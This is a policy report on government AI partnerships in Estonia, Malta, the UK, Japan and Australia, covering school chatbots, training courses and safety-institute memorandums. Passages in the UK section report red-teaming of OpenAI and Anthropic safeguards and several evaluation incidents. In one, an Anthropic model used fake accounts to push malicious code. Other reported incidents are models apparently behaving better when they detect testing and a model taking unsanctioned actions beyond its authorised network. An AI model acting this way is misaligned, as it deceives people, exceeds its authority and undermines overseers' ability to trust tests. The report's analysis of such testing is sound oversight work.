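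AI Leap decides which year groups take part, and it started with pupils aged roughly 16 to 18. In its second year, the programme adds vocational schools and a new tenth grade. In the lower grades, the plan provides tools and training only for teachers.

Estonia's data protection authority, Andmekaitse Inspektsioon (2025), told schools to check with a specialist that they had a legal basis, and to carry out an impact assessment, before choosing a chatbot. Its *Rakenduste kasutamine haridusasutuste töös* (2026) adds that a school generally needs a data-processing agreement with any provider that handles personal data for it.

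Pupils get their rules on AI from their own school. Hugo Treffneri Gümnaasium's *TI-rakenduse kasutamise kord* (2026) took effect on 19 January 2026, shortly before pupils got the app, and covers ChatGPT, Gemini and similar tools. Pupils may use them to collect ideas, simplify a hard topic or practise vocabulary. They may not hand in graded work made with AI without acknowledging it, use a chatbot in a test without permission, or use one to ridicule a classmate or teacher. Nobody may enter names, addresses, grades or recognisable photographs, so pupils may not ask a chatbot to turn the class photo into a comic. Teachers must check AI-generated material before they use it in class. They must also explain the risks to pupils and teach them to tell facts from guesses.

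The school's rules make the advice mandatory, at least on paper. The date suggests that the school wrote them because the app was coming. Their content comes more from data protection law than from OpenAI, and on one point they are stricter than the draft law, which let schools enter sensitive data, such as health information, when teaching required it. The rules would probably stay in place if the supplier changed, since they apply to any chatbot and the school reviews them every year. It is harder to judge whether people follow them, but if Visak is right about the diaries, some pupils must already be breaking the ban on personal data.

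AI Leap relies on teachers to pass such habits on to each other. It trained two lead teachers in every school to run learning communities, where colleagues work out how to use the tools in their own subjects. Visak argues that teachers lose what they learn in top-down courses as soon as they return to the classroom. By his count, about two-thirds of the schools had active communities by the end of the first year.

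### Malta's two-hour course

According to the Government of Malta's *Malta first in the world* (2026), the government announced a public AI course in its October 2025 budget, before it had a deal with OpenAI. The foreign minister, Ian Borg, then held meetings in Silicon Valley, and Maltese diplomats put OpenAI in touch with the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA), the public body in charge of the course. In the government's account, OpenAI's contribution was a reward for finishing the course.

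The course opened in May 2026. It is free, takes about two hours and is available in Maltese and English to citizens and residents with an electronic identity account. Those who finish can choose a year of either ChatGPT Plus (the paid version of the chatbot) or Microsoft's 365 Personal Copilot. OpenAI's announcement (OpenAI, 2026) left out the Microsoft option, which made ChatGPT appear to be the only choice.

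The University of Malta developed the course. Its three compulsory modules cover the fundamentals of AI and its critical use, AI in everyday life, and AI for learning. MDIA's *AI for All (AI għal Kulħadd)* says participants will learn to spot unreliable or misleading answers, protect their personal data, and decide when to use AI. It also mentions safe and ethical use, but lists no topic on deliberate misuse, such as fraud or faked images, though the first module may cover it. Participants can get the subscription without taking the optional module for teachers, parents and schools.

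Requiring people to take the course before they get the subscription is a good idea, because everyone who gets it this way has seen at least some material on errors and privacy. But anyone can still use the free version of ChatGPT without taking a course.

The subscription lasts 12 months from activation, and MDIA accepts no obligation to renew it or pay for more. The first subscriptions will therefore run out in the spring of 2027. Each person can then pay, go back to a free version or stop. They can still apply what they learned about checking answers to any chatbot. OpenAI and Microsoft will have a list of people who have spent a year getting used to the paid product. Neither OpenAI nor the government said in their announcements what the arrangement cost.

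### What the studies measure

MDIA does not appear to have published any evaluation of the Maltese course. A count of certificates would show how many people finished it, but not whether it made them more careful. To test that, MDIA could show a sample of people a chatbot's answer with a planted error six months after they finish the course, and compare their responses with those of people who have not yet taken it.

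Estonia has more data, mostly on use. In May 2026 OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT Edu "now reaches over 20,000 students" there. Visak's figures for the same month show that 19,674 pupils had been invited and 12,417 had opened an account. Only 5,705, fewer than three in ten of those invited, had used the app that month, so OpenAI's figure describes access rather than use. The programme missed its targets for both accounts and monthly use. OpenAI also reported that over a million students in Jordan had "engaged" with an AI assistant called Siraj, but that figure may also describe access rather than use.

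Like OpenAI's figures from Kazakhstan, these numbers measure adoption, not safety. A pupil who uses the app to copy an answer counts the same as one who uses it to find his own mistake.

In the programme's spring survey, 182 pupils rated their overall satisfaction at 3.07 on average, against a target of 4.2. Only 20 per cent were enthusiastic about recommending the app, and the overall score of −27.5 on that question implies that nearly half were unhappy with it. Several complained that it asked too many questions, or that ordinary ChatGPT was better. The sample is small and may not be representative, but the programme has little reason to exaggerate pupils' dissatisfaction.

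Teachers' habits changed slowly. AI Leap surveyed 1,117 teachers in late 2025 and 880 in spring 2026. The share who had changed homework because of AI rose from 66 to 71 per cent, and the share who had changed how they grade rose from 29 to 31 per cent. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear whether the programme caused these small changes. For a master's thesis, *TI-Hüppe programmi rakendumine gümnaasiumi matemaatikaõpetajate praktikas*, Kivi (2026) interviewed seven mathematics teachers. They said that pupils used AI widely, often just to get solutions quickly, and that the AI Leap app had not become popular because its step-by-step guidance was not what pupils expected.

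The Estonian study that OpenAI has promised to publish is a randomised trial. The University of Tartu is running it with Stanford University and OpenAI, using pupils' chat logs, standardised tests, and measures of motivation and persistence. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) gives the number of pupils as nearly 20,000, while Visak's slides give more than 9,000. Apolitical expected findings in 2026. Visak's timetable has interim results in the 2026/27 school year and full results a year later, and no results appear to have come out by mid-November 2026. The trial could also show whether pupils with the app give up sooner on hard problems, which would be a sign of unhealthy dependence.

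The researchers are not fully independent of the supplier. OpenAI provides the app, helped design the measures and takes part in the trial, and its announcement names no funder. According to the University of Tartu's *ChatGPT Education*, the university has a one-year agreement for ChatGPT Edu that ends in December 2026. These ties are a reason to want the data and methods published, but not to dismiss the results in advance. Tartu's researchers have published unwelcome findings before. Research in Estonia's *Frequent use of artificial intelligence may hinder students’ academic performance* (2025) describes a study of 231 students by two of them, Marina Lepp and Joosep Kaimre. Saadjärv, the ministry official, supervised Kivi's unflattering thesis. Visak (2025) also described long-term evaluations that the ministry commissioned from the universities of Tartu and Tallinn. These could act as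 a check on the trial if they are separate from it.

OpenAI has published early results from its own randomised trial of study mode, a ChatGPT setting that guides students through a problem. More than 300 college students prepared for exams using either one of two versions of study mode or ordinary online resources, such as Google Search and YouTube, without AI. Those with access to study mode scored about 15 per cent higher in microeconomics. In neuroscience the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and technical problems had cut into some students' study time. The trial measured exam scores after short sessions, among students older than most of Estonia's pupils. It did not test whether students noticed errors or protected their data, and OpenAI says the more important question is whether the gains last.

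### Dependence on a supplier

Markeviciute (2026), in *A technorealistic approach to AI literacy in Estonian schools*, argues that the worst thing an education ministry could do is buy premium licences for a single AI tool and leave teachers without continuing support. She praises Estonia for mixing tools and supporting its teachers. The praise is mostly fair, because the law, the school rules, the 19 criteria and the language institute's tests would still be useful if Estonia replaced ChatGPT. In October 2025 the ministry hoped to let pupils choose between ChatGPT and Gemini, but the pupil figures in Visak's slides cover only the ChatGPT app. The contract is secret, so nobody outside the foundation and OpenAI can say what leaving would cost.

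A second supplier also protects Estonia against only some risks. If OpenAI raised its prices, schools could move to Gemini. But OpenAI and Google are both American, like Malta's two suppliers, so the US government could restrict any of them, as it briefly restricted Anthropic. Estonia has no good way to protect itself against such restrictions until a European model meets the ministry's criteria.

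Company-written teaching is less of a problem in these two countries than elsewhere, because Estonian psychologists defined what the app should do and a Maltese university wrote the course. Other members of Education for Countries may rely more on OpenAI's own training and certificates, especially if they have few specialists. In Slovakia, by OpenAI's account, a ministry team used the company's AI agents to draft revised professional standards for teachers. Officials could correct the draft, but they started from text written by a supplier's product. OpenAI also has an interest in what such materials leave out, because it launched the programme to increase the use of AI. It has good reason to teach people to check an answer, but less reason to teach them when not to use a chatbot, which the Maltese course is meant to cover.

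The programmes' defenders reply that pupils were already using chatbots. Before AI Leap, between 64 and 90 per cent of Estonian students used them, mostly commercial tools and with little guidance. "They are using it anyway, we can't block them," Emma Loore Sinitamm, who oversees technology at a Tallinn high school, told The Innovator. This is a strong argument against a ban but a weaker one for the app, because pupils can still open ordinary ChatGPT in another tab, and many evidently do.

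AI Leap plans to make the app's behaviour more flexible in its second year. If the app asks fewer questions and gives answers more quickly, more pupils will probably use it, but it will also be more like the chatbot it was meant to replace.

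## The United Kingdom and Japan: agreements with AI safety institutes

The Institute of the Estonian Language tests how well models suit Estonia, while Britain's AI Security Institute tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The British institute often tests models before their public release, which requires the developer's permission. In return, the company gets a free evaluation by specialists who know more than it does about weapons and national security.

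### Three British memorandums

The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which signed and published memorandums with three developers in 2025: *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* in February, *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* in July, and *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* in December. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but the party to its memorandum is Google LLC of California.

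| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Continue existing research with the institute on capabilities and security risks | Work together on the same subjects, which "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information | Give the institute "priority technical access" to frontier models; do joint research; share more information on what models can do |
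| Public services | Explore AI tools that help citizens find government information and services online | Look for uses across government, possibly including justice, defence and education technology | Explore a "Gemini for Government" offer; seek to develop a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum |
| Infrastructure | Explore ways to secure the supply chain for advanced AI | Look for ways to deliver the government's plans, possibly by joining its AI Growth Zones for data centres | Support the launch of automated laboratories |
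| Legal force | Voluntary and not binding | Voluntary and not binding | Voluntary and not binding; lasts 36 months; no financial commitments |

Only Google DeepMind promised access to its models. That promise is loose because the memorandum sets no date by which the institute must receive a model and does not define "priority". Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government to support prosperity and security*, called the partnership a blueprint for other countries. If several governments obtained priority access, "priority" would mean even less. Anthropic agreed to continue research already under way. OpenAI could skip every item that its partnership "may include" and still claim to have followed the text, as long as it cooperated in some other way.

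The testing predates all three memorandums. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, wrote that Google DeepMind had worked with the institute on tests of its most capable models since November 2023, when Britain founded it. The other two memorandums also mention existing partnerships. The practice goes back to the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park that month, where several governments and the leading developers endorsed working together on tests of the next generation of models. In this case, the host government did much to spread the practice, and the companies adopted it.

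The memorandums probably mattered more for business. DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website. The assistant will start by helping people find work and training. Anthropic says this project builds on its memorandum. The memorandum does not prejudice future purchasing decisions, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic had an unfair advantage. But the same department now examines Anthropic's models and relies on one of them. Of the three memorandums, only Google DeepMind's addresses conflicts of interest, and it covers only conflicts that could affect procurement.

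Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* raised a related worry that regulators who come to depend on OpenAI's tools may be more inclined to favour the company in policy decisions. The institute is not a regulator, but DSIT would have a large part in writing any British law on AI. Engadget also noted that the OpenAI memorandum leaves the government free to accept a better offer from Anthropic. That reduces the risk that the government will come to depend on one supplier, but not the risk that it will depend on the industry.

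### How the institute tests a model

The UK AI Safety Institute (now the UK AI Security Institute) explained its methods in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) and, later that year, in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It has grown a lot since then, so some details have probably changed.

The institute begins by choosing which models to test. It cannot test them all, so it estimates which ones are likely to match or beat the best existing models, partly from the computing power used to train them. It also chooses which risks to examine. In 2024 it concentrated on the misuse of models in chemistry, biology and cyberattacks; their effects on people and society; their ability to act on their own; and the strength of developers' safeguards.

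The institute writes its tests before it has the model. Staff document the tasks and scoring and draft the report, and reviewers approve all of this in advance. This saves time once the model arrives and makes it harder to fit the method to the results.

Next, the developer provides access. The institute asks for the version that the public will get and a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse dangerous requests. It also asks to switch off safeguards, train the model further and talk to the company's own testers. The institute cannot require any of this, but without it, a test may show only that a model refuses dangerous requests, and not what it could do for someone who got past its refusals.

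The quickest tests are automated, and include sets of questions that another model marks and tasks such as finding a piece of text hidden in a target computer. They take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results are worrying, specialists spend another week or two looking for new ways round the safeguards. A large jump in ability can lead to several weeks of expert work, which may include a study of whether people do better at a task with the model than with an internet search alone. A developer that hands over its model ten working days before launch therefore leaves time for little more than the automated tests. Developers have given outside evaluators anything from no time before release to more than 20 working days.

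The institute aims to report its findings to the developer before release. It keeps the details of its method confidential because a company that knew the questions could train its model to pass, deliberately or by accident. For the same reason, the institute wants guarantees that the developer will not record its queries.

The institute cannot delay a release, whatever it finds. It gives its feedback without any warranty and does not declare models safe.

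The institute has more say over publication. It aims to publish some of its results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive and national security information. A developer could object that a passage reveals trade secrets. The institute also has a reason to be tactful, since it will want access to the developer's next model.

### Two sets of repairs

In May 2025 the institute began attacking the safeguards that OpenAI had built to stop people from using GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer, to cause biological harm. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company supplied helpful-only models, prototypes of its safeguards, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

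The two teams met about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August. The institute attacked OpenAI's defences, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. In response to more than a dozen detailed reports from the institute, OpenAI corrected configuration faults in the product, changed how it enforced some policies, and retrained some of the filters that detect dangerous content. OpenAI said the institute thought the whole system had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, anyone trying to develop a general way round it would have set off many warnings first.

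Anthropic gave early versions of its filters to the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They tested several of these before the company released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), government testers found a general method of getting harmful exchanges past the filters. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness rather than block only that method. It did not specify which institute found the method, so Britain may deserve all or only part of the credit.

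Both accounts come from the companies, which published them on the same day in September 2025 and chose which failures to mention. The UK AI Security Institute welcomed the posts. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, referred readers to the posts and said they described concrete improvements. These responses offer some confirmation from the people who did the testing, but they don't separately describe what the testers found.

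The link between the tests and the repairs is still much clearer than the link between a training course and a teacher's habits. The institute reported specific faults, which OpenAI then fixed. OpenAI might have found some anyway, since it and its partners spent more than 5,000 hours testing its biological safeguards. The institute also had help that a real attacker would lack, so some weaknesses would have been hard to exploit. But a few officials in one host government changed a product that people use all over the world, which no committee in Chile or ministry in Estonia has yet been able to do.

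### Unfavourable results and a missing model

The institute has also produced results that embarrassed a developer. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts during one of the institute's evaluations to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested.

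They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because Anthropic's training had improved or because the models had detected that they were being tested. If the second explanation is right, a good result before release is weaker evidence of how a model will behave afterwards, and the same would apply to any institute's tests. A separate research agreement that the British institute signed with Google DeepMind in December 2025 may partly address this problem. It includes research on how to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This might show whether a model has noticed the test, if the written reasoning reflects its actual reasoning.

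OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also went beyond its instructions in one of the institute's evaluations. The institute had authorised it to attack only a simulated network, but the model took two unsanctioned actions, one involving an access credential that another company's agent had left exposed. According to OpenAI, the institute said one possible cause was that it had not explained how the model could use the open internet. The incident was therefore embarrassing for the institute too. Before handing over its next model, a developer could reasonably ask how the institute will keep its tests away from real people and systems.

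*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported on 9 September 2026 that Anthropic had released its latest Mythos model without sending it to the institute. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests.

The order of events does not establish that the institute's unwelcome findings caused the break. Anthropic had been changing its security practices since it disclosed in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and those changes might have affected outside testing. The break may also have been brief. The October dispute suggests that the institute had results on some newer models by then, but it is unclear whether it got them before release.

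Whatever its reason, Anthropic did not need one under the February 2025 memorandum, which contains no promise to submit any model. If Google DeepMind made the same omission before the end of 2028, it would have to explain how that fitted with "priority technical access", although DSIT could not take it to court.

Meanwhile, Anthropic also gave the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos 5. *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (The News International, 2026) reported the European Commission's confirmation the day after the news about Britain. In October, six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, received nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that Anthropic also gave them work computers and office space, and cannot veto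 the risk analysis they publish.

METR's terms are in some ways better than the institute's, because its staff can see how Anthropic works, not just the models Anthropic chooses to send. But METR lacks a government's classified knowledge of who might misuse a model and how, which the institute gives as a main reason for state testing. It also can't advise ministers with the same authority. Anthropic chose METR, just as it chose to admit the institute, so it could presumably end either arrangement.

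### Anthropic's week in Tokyo

Anthropic signed its agreement with Japan's AI Safety Institute on 29 October 2025, the same week it opened an office in Tokyo, its first in the Asia-Pacific. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Prime Minister Takaichi, spoke to a committee of the governing Liberal Democratic Party and visited customers. Anthropic also held an event for more than 150 start-ups and founders, extended a partnership with an art museum, and joined a group that supports the Hiroshima AI Process, an international framework for safe AI that began under Japan's G7 presidency.

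Amodei called Japan "a vital hub for growing our business". Anthropic named Rakuten, Panasonic and Nomura Research Institute among its customers, and said its annualised revenue in the region had grown more than tenfold in a year. The safety agreement was part of a commercial launch, so the company had a good reason to sign something that week, whether or not the two sides had planned any work. The agreement could still have been sincere.

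Japan's agreement with Anthropic is much more limited than what Britain has. The Japan AI Safety Institute's summary, *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025), lists exchanging information and good practice on how companies can evaluate their models, discussing trends, and supporting work on tools and benchmarks that could be used internationally. It does not mention receiving or testing models.

Neither side appears to have published anything from the agreement so far. Five months after the signing, the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) recorded the ceremony but no joint test, paper or tool. A July 2026 presentation by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) lists guides to evaluation, data quality and incident response, but nothing from the Anthropic agreement. The two sides may have had useful private conversations, since the status report mentions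 exchanges of opinion with unnamed overseas AI companies.

The status report also describes how British and American institutes evaluate models with companies, then says that Japan "also needs to explore" such cooperation. The report postdates the agreement with Anthropic, so it evidently does not treat that agreement as having settled the matter.

The Japanese institute's limited capacity is part of the explanation. By its own count, it had about 30 full-time and part-time staff in March 2026, compared with about 200 at the British institute. It coordinates its work with 12 ministries and agencies and five other organisations, and it says these layers make it hard to respond quickly. The Japanese government plans to double the institute's staff and have it evaluate models. The institute has built a free evaluation tool that it could run if a developer gave it access.

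In May 2026 the institute also signed an agreement with OpenAI. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026), the two will explore cooperation on safety evaluation, benchmarks and cybersecurity. The agreement adds topics for discussion but still doesn't give the institute access to models.

Japan did get access to an important Anthropic model that spring, by another route. Anthropic had unveiled Claude Mythos in April and restricted it to about 50 organisations because its skill at finding software weaknesses is also useful to attackers. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, at a meeting on 12 May that access was coming, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon*. On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 additional organisations in more than 15 countries, including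 the Japanese government and several banks.

Japan received access to Mythos for cyber defence. Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026) reported that the National Cybersecurity Office would work with companies to repair their software. The safety agreement played no visible part. Japan's finance ministry got the news from the developer's home government, and these reports do not mention the institute that had signed the agreement with the developer seven months earlier.

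Mythos may yet give the institute a larger role. *Japan Revises AI Basic Plan Six Months In* (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026) reports that on 19 June the government released a draft revision of its national AI plan that named Mythos as a source of growing cyberattack risk. Tech Jacks Solutions expected the plan to make the institute responsible for evaluating the cyber abilities of frontier models. If the final version does so without requiring developers to provide their models, the institute will have to test models it has no right to obtain.

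### What the regional offices are for

Anthropic has not published a breakdown of its Tokyo staff. When it opened the office, it introduced Hidetoshi Tojo as president for Japan and said the team would work with partners in industry, government and culture. The opening week involved customers and start-ups, which suggests that a large part of the team's work is selling Claude and helping firms use it. Anthropic did not mention any safety researchers in Tokyo.

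Executives from abroad do some of Anthropic's policy work in Japan. In May 2026, Masaaki Taira, the governing party's cybersecurity chief, met Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, in Tokyo to discuss Mythos. According to Taira, cited in Jiji Press' *Anthropic Executive Vows to Cooperate with Japan on Mythos*, Sellitto promised to cooperate and called Japan one of the company's most important countries. In early June, Taira met executives visiting Japan. The Tokyo office may well have policy staff who arranged these meetings, but decisions about who could use Mythos were made elsewhere, by Anthropic's leaders and perhaps in Washington.

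Companies often open or expand offices in a country around the time they sign agreements with its government. DSIT announced its memorandum with OpenAI along with an expansion of the company's British office, and Anthropic later opened an office in Singapore and signed a memorandum with the government there. These arrangements give ministers investment to announce and give companies introductions, but for safety testing the useful contact is an engineer who can fix a fault. OpenAI's repairs in 2025 depended on frequent meetings between the institute and the company's technical teams, and such meetings can take place by video. A sales office in the same city as a safety institute would add little unless its staff could get a report to the right people quickly.

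### Shared methods and voluntary access

Anthropic presented its Japanese agreement as a step towards "shared standards for AI evaluation". Safety institutes have begun to share methods. The American and British institutes jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, and the British institute gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run its tests. An international network of institutes, whose ten members include Japan, has run joint exercises, including one on testing models in different languages. Australia and Britain agreed in May 2026 to share good practice between their institutes.

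Most of this cooperation is between governments. The network published its language exercise before Anthropic signed with Japan, and the institutes produced its February 2026 document on consensus in evaluation. They agreed, among other things, that an evaluation should have a clear purpose, which suggests that the shared standards are still at an early stage. Developers supplied models and, in Britain's case, showed testers how their safeguards worked. Japan's agreements with the companies have not yet visibly contributed to the cooperation.

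Companies have a commercial reason to want common methods, since a developer could go through one set of tests instead of ten if institutes accepted one another's results. Washington and London also see a connection with trade. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Britain lists work on best practice by the two countries' institutes alongside promoting exports of chips, data centres and models. These commercial interests are not a reason to reject common tests, but an institute should be able to add its own when the shared set misses a local danger.

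Shared testing methods can remain in use after a company falls out with a government. If Anthropic never gave Britain another model, anyone could still use Inspect. But each developer can withdraw access to its models, and a common way to test models does not oblige anyone to submit one.

Testing by the British institute may nevertheless be turning into a norm. Reporters treated it as news when Anthropic left the institute out, which suggests that people had expected the test. That expectation could make a company hesitate to skip testing even though it has no legal duty to test. The expectation is much weaker in Japan, where the public agreements give people no reason to expect a test. Even in Britain, news coverage is a mild penalty for a company that would rather launch on time.

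Defenders of voluntary testing can point to the unusually deep access it has produced. OpenAI switched off its own account bans and let officials read its monitors' reasoning. If a law listed what developers had to provide, their lawyers might advise them to provide nothing more. This is a real drawback, but a law could set only a minimum. Britain could, for example, require developers to give the institute a helpful-only model four weeks before release and leave the weekly meetings voluntary. To enforce such a rule against a foreign company, Britain would have to be willing to fine the company or keep its model off the British market, which would be harder if the model also ran the assistant on GOV.UK.

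## Australia and Anthropic: what each side put into the memorandum

Australia's industry department, Treasury and prime minister's department have released emails and briefs about their negotiations with Anthropic under freedom of information law. Britain and Japan have published little about theirs. Australian officials blacked out many passages, but the rest gives a fair idea of what each side wanted before Dario Amodei signed a memorandum in Canberra on 1 April 2026. The memorandum was the first agreement of its kind under the National AI Plan, which Australia had released in December 2025.

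### The clauses

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026) has five short parts and no budget, timetable or committee. The parties plan technical exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute and similar bodies so that both sides understand what new models can do and what risks they pose. Anthropic will also explore safety research with Australian universities. The memorandum does not entitle the institute to test a model before or after its release.

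Anthropic (2026) described the agreement more generously in its own announcement, promising to share its findings on new capabilities and risks and to take part in joint safety and security evaluations. The memorandum doesn't mention joint evaluations, though "technical exchanges" could cover them. Both Shepparton News and iTnews' *Anthropic signs deal with federal government* nevertheless reported them as part of the agreement. An official who wanted to hold Anthropic to joint evaluations would have to cite its announcement. Anthropic also compared the arrangement to those it has with other safety institutes, including Japan's, whose agreement with the company doesn't mention testing models.

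The clause on economic data draws on Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks how people in different countries use Claude. The parties want to study AI's effects on productivity and society, especially in natural resources, agriculture, health care and finance. The Australian Treasury (2026) was already using the index in its brief for the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, which ranked Australia seventh of 116 countries for usage. An Anthropic press release attached to the brief ranked Australia fourth relative to population. The figures may come from different editions or methods, and officials would need Anthropic's help to find out. The index also covers only Claude, so it would not show the change if a bank replaced clerks with a Google product.

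Anthropic and the public service will explore training and practical uses of AI, and ways of "ensuring Anthropic models reflect democratic values". The quoted clause is the only one about how the models should behave. It doesn't define the values or make anyone responsible for checking that the models reflect them.

The memorandum ends with a statement that the parties do not intend it to have legal effect. It gives Anthropic no preference in procurement, grants or regulatory decisions, leaves the government free to deal with other companies, and commits neither side to anything further. Treasury officials called it an "umbrella" for more detailed arrangements that departments might negotiate later. Even without formal preference, a company that helps officials decide where to use AI will probably learn what they need before any tender opens.

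### The data-centre Expectations

Anthropic's firmest promise is about data centres. In most of the memorandum the company explores, welcomes or intends, but here it "will align its Australian operations" with the government's published expectations. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* (2026) came out on 23 March, nine days before the signing. The government expects operators of large new or expanded data centres to:

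1. Serve Australia's national interest, including its security and control over its data.
2. Add clean energy to offset their demand and pay their share of grid costs.
3. Use water efficiently and report how much they use.
4. Create well-paid jobs and train Australian workers.
5. Give local start-ups and researchers computing power on favourable terms, if they provide it on a large scale.

The Expectations are not legally binding. However, *Australia's new AI data centre expectations come with a green price tag*, a note by the law firm HWL Ebsworth, explained that they influence which proposals federal regulators prioritise. A developer that ignores them may have to wait longer for its permits. Treasury officials also planned to incorporate them into foreign investment screening. Anthropic therefore had a practical reason to comply, independent of the memorandum.

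The memorandum includes the Expectations because the government asked for them. On 10 March Simon Writer, an acting deputy secretary at the industry department, wrote to Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, that he wanted to discuss how the memorandum could recognise them. The next day a colleague asked staff to draft an edit. The emails are in the same release as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Meeting Brief MB26-000140* (2026), which officials wrote for the ministers meeting Amodei. Further files from the department (2026) show that officials met Anthropic on 12 March and that Writer sent the company an updated memorandum the following day. By 25 March a version marked "final" was circulating.

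Anthropic had some influence on the Expectations too. In material for the ministers' brief, officials noted that the department had consulted the company while developing them. At the 12 March meeting, officials promised to send Anthropic the draft. No released document shows what Anthropic suggested or whether the department changed the text as a result.

If Anthropic influenced the memorandum, it most likely did so in the clause on grid costs. Before Amodei met Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, on 18 February, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) briefed Charlton to ask whether Anthropic would repeat in Australia its US promises to pay for grid infrastructure, bring new power generation and reduce strain on the grid. A month later the government expected something similar from every large developer. Anthropic's pledge may not have been the model,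 since Australia had announced in December that it would write national principles for data centres, and a government worried about electricity bills would probably decide without an AI company's suggestion that data centres should pay for their own power lines. But Anthropic had helped to shape a standard whose costs it had already partly accepted, which may have given it an advantage over competitors that had made no such pledge.

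In the memorandum, Anthropic promised the Australian government that it would follow a published document on energy, water and jobs. Measures in these areas, such as paying for a power line, don't make models safer, and on model safety Anthropic promised only to hold talks with the government.

### Investment first, and copyright left out

Officials put investment at the top of their list of aims. The first four visible items in the February brief were, in order: major investments, the American grid commitments, Anthropic's problems with Australian copyright law, and a commitment to work together on the safety and security of frontier AI. The ministers' brief for 1 April listed three aims: to encourage investment, to recognise the signing of the memorandum, and to stress the need to manage AI's impact on the economy and society. Safety appeared further down, among the areas where Australia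 wanted to turn intent into action.

When Sellitto asked to see the treasurer, he used the reverse order, mentioning AI safety and national security before computing capacity. The difference in order doesn't show that Anthropic cared more about safety than Australia did, because a polite request for a meeting and an internal brief are different kinds of document. The safety clause may also have been uncontroversial by April, in which case ministers had little reason to focus the meeting on it.

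Anthropic's proposal to spend US$15 billion depended on clarity about copyright. The Treasury brief described investment in model development and data centres as "contingent on clarity of copyright settings", according to Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* (2026). A developer that trains a model in Australia generally needs permission to use copyrighted works. Anthropic wanted to know what its obligations were and how much it might owe, including to the many small rights holders it could not easily identify. It did not ask for an exemption, which the government had ruled out in October 2025.

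Officials were willing to discuss copyright but did not accept Anthropic's account of the law. Emails from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) show that it directed Anthropic to the attorney-general's copyright team in November 2025 and welcomed a meeting about copyright in March. Treasury officials warned Chalmers that Anthropic was treating American law as settled when 81 lawsuits about AI and copyright were under way in the United States. They advised him to encourage the company to keep negotiating licences. A country with experienced copyright lawyers can check a developer's legal claims, but claims about a model's dangerous abilities are harder to check because outsiders need access to the model.

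The memorandum does not mention copyright. Anthropic may have asked for a clause on it and failed to get one, or both sides may have wanted to keep a domestic political dispute out of a friendly announcement.

### An hour on safety

The released files include an undated agenda for a one-hour technical discussion between officials and Anthropic. Officials were arranging a safety meeting with the company in the last week of March, so the agenda was probably for that meeting. It sets aside ten minutes for introductions, five for closing remarks, and 15 for each of three topics: model safety, reporting and relations with government, and a subject that officials have withheld.

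The 15 minutes on model safety had to cover Anthropic's experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and Constitutional AI, and how the company tests for misuse and monitors models after release. The original 2023 RSP required stronger protection against theft and misuse if, for example, a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon.

Constitutional AI is a training method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers to fit a set of principles that Anthropic writes. Anthropic trains the model on the rewritten answers. A model then judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and Anthropic uses many such judgements in further training instead of human ratings. The method lets a developer state its aims in plain language, but Anthropic chooses the principles. If Australia wanted a say in what "democratic values" meant for Claude, it would presumably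 have to persuade Anthropic to change the principles.

The next agenda item included how Anthropic supports governments on safe adoption and "regulatory readiness". Company advice of this kind can shape a later law, but an agenda is weak evidence of influence because it does not show what anyone said or how officials responded.

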